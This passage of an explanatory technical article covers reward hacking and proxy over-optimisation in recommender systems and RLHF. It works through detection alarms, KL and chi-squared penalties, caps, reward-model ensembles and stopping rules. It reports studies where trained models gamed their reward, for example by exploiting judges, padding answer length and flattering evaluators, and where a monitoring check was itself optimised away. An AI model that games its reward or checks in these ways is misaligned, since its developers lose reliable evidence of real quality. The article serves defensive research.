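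They also calculated a "regret gap", the part of the reward's rise that the goal measure doesn't match:

gap = (rise in proxy) − α · (rise in goal measure)

Here α, calculated from the first 10% of training, converts the goal measure into units of the proxy. If the two measures are unrelated during that period, α is close to zero and the gap mostly reflects the rise in the proxy. The formula is therefore more useful when the proxy tracks the goal early in training.

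For a product, each observation in the window might be an experiment, and there are rarely enough experiments to estimate the correlation precisely. With 50 experiments and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. A team should therefore act only if the whole interval for recent experiments lies below the earlier value. It should also check whether the proxy still varies as much as before, because the correlation falls when every option scores about the same, even if the underlying relationship hasn't changed.

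A proxy can have a good overall correlation with the long-term outcome and still be misleading for some groups of users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) counts how often the proxy's effect within a group has the opposite sign to the long-term effect on everyone. This happened in 13% of cases with advertising data and 68% with video data, but the video data covers only about 7,200 people, so noise could account for many of the reversals. The paper's combined score chose the same proxies as correlation alone. It agreed with the right launch decision about 98% of the time, but this was an easy test because launching was right in 79 of the 80 simulated experiments. The list of affected groups is more useful than the score because a team can use it to decide where to look.

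### Alarms for a metric that moves alone

A change that improves a product should usually improve several measures of its quality. Schultzberg recommends using several different proxies and tracking the components of any combined metric separately. If only one component rises, the team may have found a way to raise that number without improving the product.

*SeekJudge* (2026) measures how much of a gain is unconfirmed. It compares three reward models for training agents that operate a computer. During training, both the reward model and a rule-based check decided whether each attempt had succeeded. These are the average rises in the two pass rates, in percentage points:

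| Reward model | Rise under reward model | Rise under rule-based check | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Someone who looked only at the reward would have picked CUAJudge, but the agents trained with SeekJudge improved almost twice as much under the independent check. A team could set an alarm for when the improvement under that check is less than half the rise in reward, and only CUAJudge would have triggered it here.

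Cruder alarms can be faster. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, the average answer grew from 136 tokens (pieces of words) to about 250, just under the 256-token limit. The model had to put its yes or no at the end, so many answers were cut off before reaching it. The share with a proper final answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. An alarm on length or missing answers would have caught this without anyone having to assess the legal content.

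### Refitting the proxy

Google refits its proxy every five to six months using recent experiments, and tests each new version on experiments it didn't use for fitting. For example, if people have learned to ignore a certain kind of notification, the weight on opening it should fall.

As well as refitting on a schedule, a team should refit its proxy as soon as it moves to a different class of experiments, such as from adjusting rankings to redesigning pages. Sigerson and colleagues found that proxies generally work well only for the class of experiments they came from. Before adopting new weights, the team should compare them with the old ones on the same recent experiments. If both do equally well, the change in weights may just be noise.

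Companies end obviously harmful experiments early, so they have few long experiments on bad changes to use when refitting the weights. The new weights may then look reliable for ordinary launches but give little warning of serious harm.

### Stopping early

Detection tells a team that it has gone too far, but the team can also limit how far the optimiser goes in the first place. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the angle between the reward and the goal. If the team believes this angle is at most θ, it should stop when

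(gain in reward) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain)

Change in behaviour is the distance between two policies, measured by how often each takes each action. While the reward rises faster than this threshold, every goal within the angle θ must also be improving, but below it at least one such goal is getting worse.

In the earlier feed of videos, articles and filler, replacing filler with videos gains 1.41 points of reward per unit of change, the steepest possible rate. Once the filler is gone, replacing articles with videos gains only 0.71. That is below the threshold of 1.22 for θ = 60°, so training stops when the filler runs out, which is also when value to users peaks, at 1.2.

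The rule can also miss real improvements, because it protects against a fall in any goal within the assumed angle, and most of those goals would still be rising when it stops training. If the true angle is only 16° but the team can't rule out 60°, training stops at the same point, where value is 1.9, and misses the final rise to 2.0. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true goal but gave up between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. If the team assumes too small an angle, the rule may offer no protection. With a true angle of 60° and an assumed limit of 20°, the threshold would be 0.48, and training would continue until value had fallen to 1.0.

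Few product teams could estimate this angle, but they can instead save versions of the policy during training and keep the one with the best held-out score. This may lose very little performance. In the medical experiment, the best version from ordinary training scored 31.2% with the stronger judge, compared with 31.5% for the best version from the two modified methods that Yang and colleagues tested.

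### Penalising departures from the current policy

A departure penalty, such as the KL term in a chat model's reward, keeps the new policy close to one whose behaviour the team already knows. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies each action's probability under π₀ by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

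Suppose the current policy sends a notification 20% of the time, and sending earns 0.5 more reward than not sending. The new policy sends 29% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with β = 0.1.

The KL penalty works less well against very large reward errors on rare actions. Suppose the current policy takes an action once in 10,000 decisions, and a bug gives that action 10 extra points. With β = 1, its probability rises to 69%, because exp(10) is about 22,000. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a proof that a chi-squared penalty gives guarantees that KL can't. This penalty averages the squares of the relative changes in probability, so an action's probability grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. With the same β, the action in the example would reach only 0.06%. A chi-squared penalty would also hold back a rare action whose high reward is correct.

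A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the model has changed little. Sahoo and Shenk used a KL penalty with β = 0.02. By step 45 of 476, the KL was only about 0.007, but accuracy on 84 test questions had fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33%. The penalty was then about 0.00015, while the reward had risen by about 0.26.

Developers disagree about whether the penalty is worth having. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that it slows training and may not improve the result, and that several recent models were trained without it on tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits the damage a bad reward can do but doesn't correct the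 reward itself. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when the reward comes from checking maths answers against known solutions than when it comes from a model trained to predict what people like.

Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise how steeply the reward changes when the model changes slightly. If a small change in formatting greatly increases a judge's score, the higher score is probably a mistake. Their method did better than a KL penalty across a range of tasks and prevented a small model from exploiting its judge on maths problems. It doesn't rule out consistent errors, though. A judge that rewards every kind of flattery might do so smoothly, with no steep changes to penalise.

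### Caps and diminishing returns

A weight pays the same for every extra unit of a metric, while a cap stops paying at a chosen level:

capped reward = w₁·min(m₁, c₁) + w₂·min(m₂, c₂) + …

In the earlier feed, where a share x of sensational items brings 10x clicks and a value of 10x − 10x², capping the reward at 5 clicks removes any incentive to raise x above 0.5. But every share from 0.5 to 1 earns the same reward, so training could still end at 1, where value is zero. Adding a small departure penalty makes 0.5 the best of these shares, because it is the closest to the current share of 0.1.

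The cap has to be low enough to take effect. Sahoo and Shenk capped each feature at three standard deviations above its average, which for length was about 308 words. That exceeded what could fit in the 256-token limit, so longer answers always earned more. They recommend setting the cap below the longest length that fits, and also asking for the answer first. A team can cap a metric near the highest level at which its experiments have shown the north star improving, and raise the cap when it has evidence from higher levels. Until then, the team gives up any real gains beyond the cap.

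Diminishing returns are a gentler version. Schultzberg suggests that liking songs may improve retention only up to a point, which a square root or logarithm can roughly represent. Suppose the feed that earns 2 for a video and 1 for an article no longer contains filler. A weighted sum then leads to all videos, which give users a value of 1.0. If the reward is instead 2√v + √a, where v and a are the shares of videos and articles, the mix with the highest reward is 80% videos and 20% articles, and the value to users rises to 1.2. This is still well below the 2.0 they would get from articles alone, because the curve makes the mix less extreme but doesn't correct the weights.

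As with Chebyshev scalarisation, the system can't score each decision separately, because the value of another visit depends on how many the user has already made. Caps and curves also don't protect anything the reward leaves out.

### Cautious scoring with several reward models

If several reward models disagree about a reply, at least one of them must be wrong. A cautious score therefore subtracts something for disagreement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the formula

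cautious score = mean − variance / (2β)

for normally distributed uncertainty, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A weak penalty lets the policy move further towards replies with inflated scores, so it calls for more caution.

Suppose three models score one reply 6, 6 and 6, and another 9, 8 and 2. The second reply has the higher mean, 6.3, but its variance is 9.6, so with β = 5 its cautious score is 5.4, below the first reply's 6. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead uses the lowest score in the group, together with a KL penalty. The lowest score would also favour the first reply, by 6 to 2.

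Errors that the models share are a serious weakness. If all three give a flattering reply 9, they don't disagree and the score stays at 9. In general, if each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k models has an error variance of

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With a correlation of 0.6, using five models instead of one reduces the variance by only 32%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 40%. Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that the models don't share. Models that learned from the same ratings tend to share the raters' biases, so varying the data and the raters is better than just retraining the same model. *A Unifying Lens* cites a study whose title gives its conclusion, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

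Another cautious approach is to penalise replies that are unlike the reward model's training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that this works better than picking the highest-scoring reply, but only in a simplified setting that isn't meant to be realistic. The penalty will also reject some replies that are unfamiliar because they are unusually good.

Yang and colleagues get some of the benefit of several rewards from a single judge. At each training step they ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria, the same ones for every answer to a given question, so the model can't rely on one trick to earn a reward every time. On science questions, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% without the change. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change, so the method slowed over-optimisation but didn't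 stop it.

### When to stop raising a weight

Suppose a social app with 10 million users plans to raise the weight on replies in five steps. Its north star metric is daily active users. At each step, it leaves a new random 2% of users on the previous weight. It also keeps an original holdback of 2% on the old version. Replies rise at every step.

Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half of its long-term size. In this invented example, half of the remaining effect appears each month, and the company takes one step a month:

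| Step | Eventual effect on daily users, compared with the old version | Average reading from original holdback, one month after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40% | +0.20% |
| 2 | +0.60% | +0.40% |
| 3 | +0.60% | +0.50% |
| 4 | +0.40% | +0.45% |
| 5 | 0 | +0.23% |

The best place to stop is step 2 or 3. The original holdback is a poor guide to when to stop, because the gain it measures hardly changes at step 4 and is still positive at step 5, when the eventual gain has disappeared. The smaller groups kept on the previous weight are more useful because they isolate the effect of the latest step. But step 4 eventually causes a loss of 0.2 points, of which only 0.1 shows after a month, and that is too small to detect reliably with a standard error of about 0.11 points.

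The company's choice of rule therefore matters a great deal. Under one rule, it continues unless the latest step did statistically significant harm, in which case it goes back a step. Under the other, it continues only if the latest step brought a significant gain, and otherwise stays where it is. With a one-sided 5% test, these are the chances of where it ends up:

| Rule | Wait after each step | Step 1 | Step 2 or 3 | Step 4 or 5 |
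|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unless harm is significant | 1 month | under 1% | 27% | 73% |
| Continue only if gain is significant | 1 month | 43% | 56% | 1% |
| Continue only if gain is significant | 3 months | 6% | 92% | 2% |

Requiring evidence of a gain almost always prevents overshooting, even with a short wait. The main risk is then stopping too soon, which loses 0.2 points here. A three-month wait greatly reduces that risk, but the company will usually need six to nine months to finish.

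The company could use larger groups instead of running a longer test. In Chou's formula, the number of users needed to detect an effect is proportional to 1/τ², where τ is the size of the effect. After one month, 50% of the eventual effect is visible, compared with 87.5% after three, so a one-month test needs about three times as many users to be equally reliable. The company might accept the shorter test for a change that is easy to reverse. It should test for longer if the harm would be hard to undo, for instance if users turn off notifications for good.

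### Whether the checks can fail too

Every check described here relies on another proxy. Flattery can raise survey scores, a stronger judge has its own biases, and even retention isn't the goal. If a team keeps choosing whatever passes its checks, it is optimising for the checks as well.

Sahoo and Shenk saw a check fail in this way. They had designed a score to detect answers that merely sounded like a lawyer's, but the score depended mostly on length, and the training reward made answers longer. After training, almost every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones. They conclude that a check has to be structurally independent of the reward it monitors.

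However, a measure kept out of training usually faces much weaker optimisation. The medical model's reward influenced every update over 600 steps. The stronger judge graded the model only every 20 steps, which gives 30 versions to choose from, and choosing one of 30 conveys less than five bits of information about how that judge scores answers. That is too little for the model to learn many ways of exploiting the judge, but the choice can still favour a version that scored well by chance, so the team should test the chosen version again on new questions.

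This protection disappears if the team starts training on the check. If a survey reveals a problem, adding its score to the reward may well improve the product. But training will then optimise the survey score along with the other metrics, so the team will need a new independent measure before the next training run.
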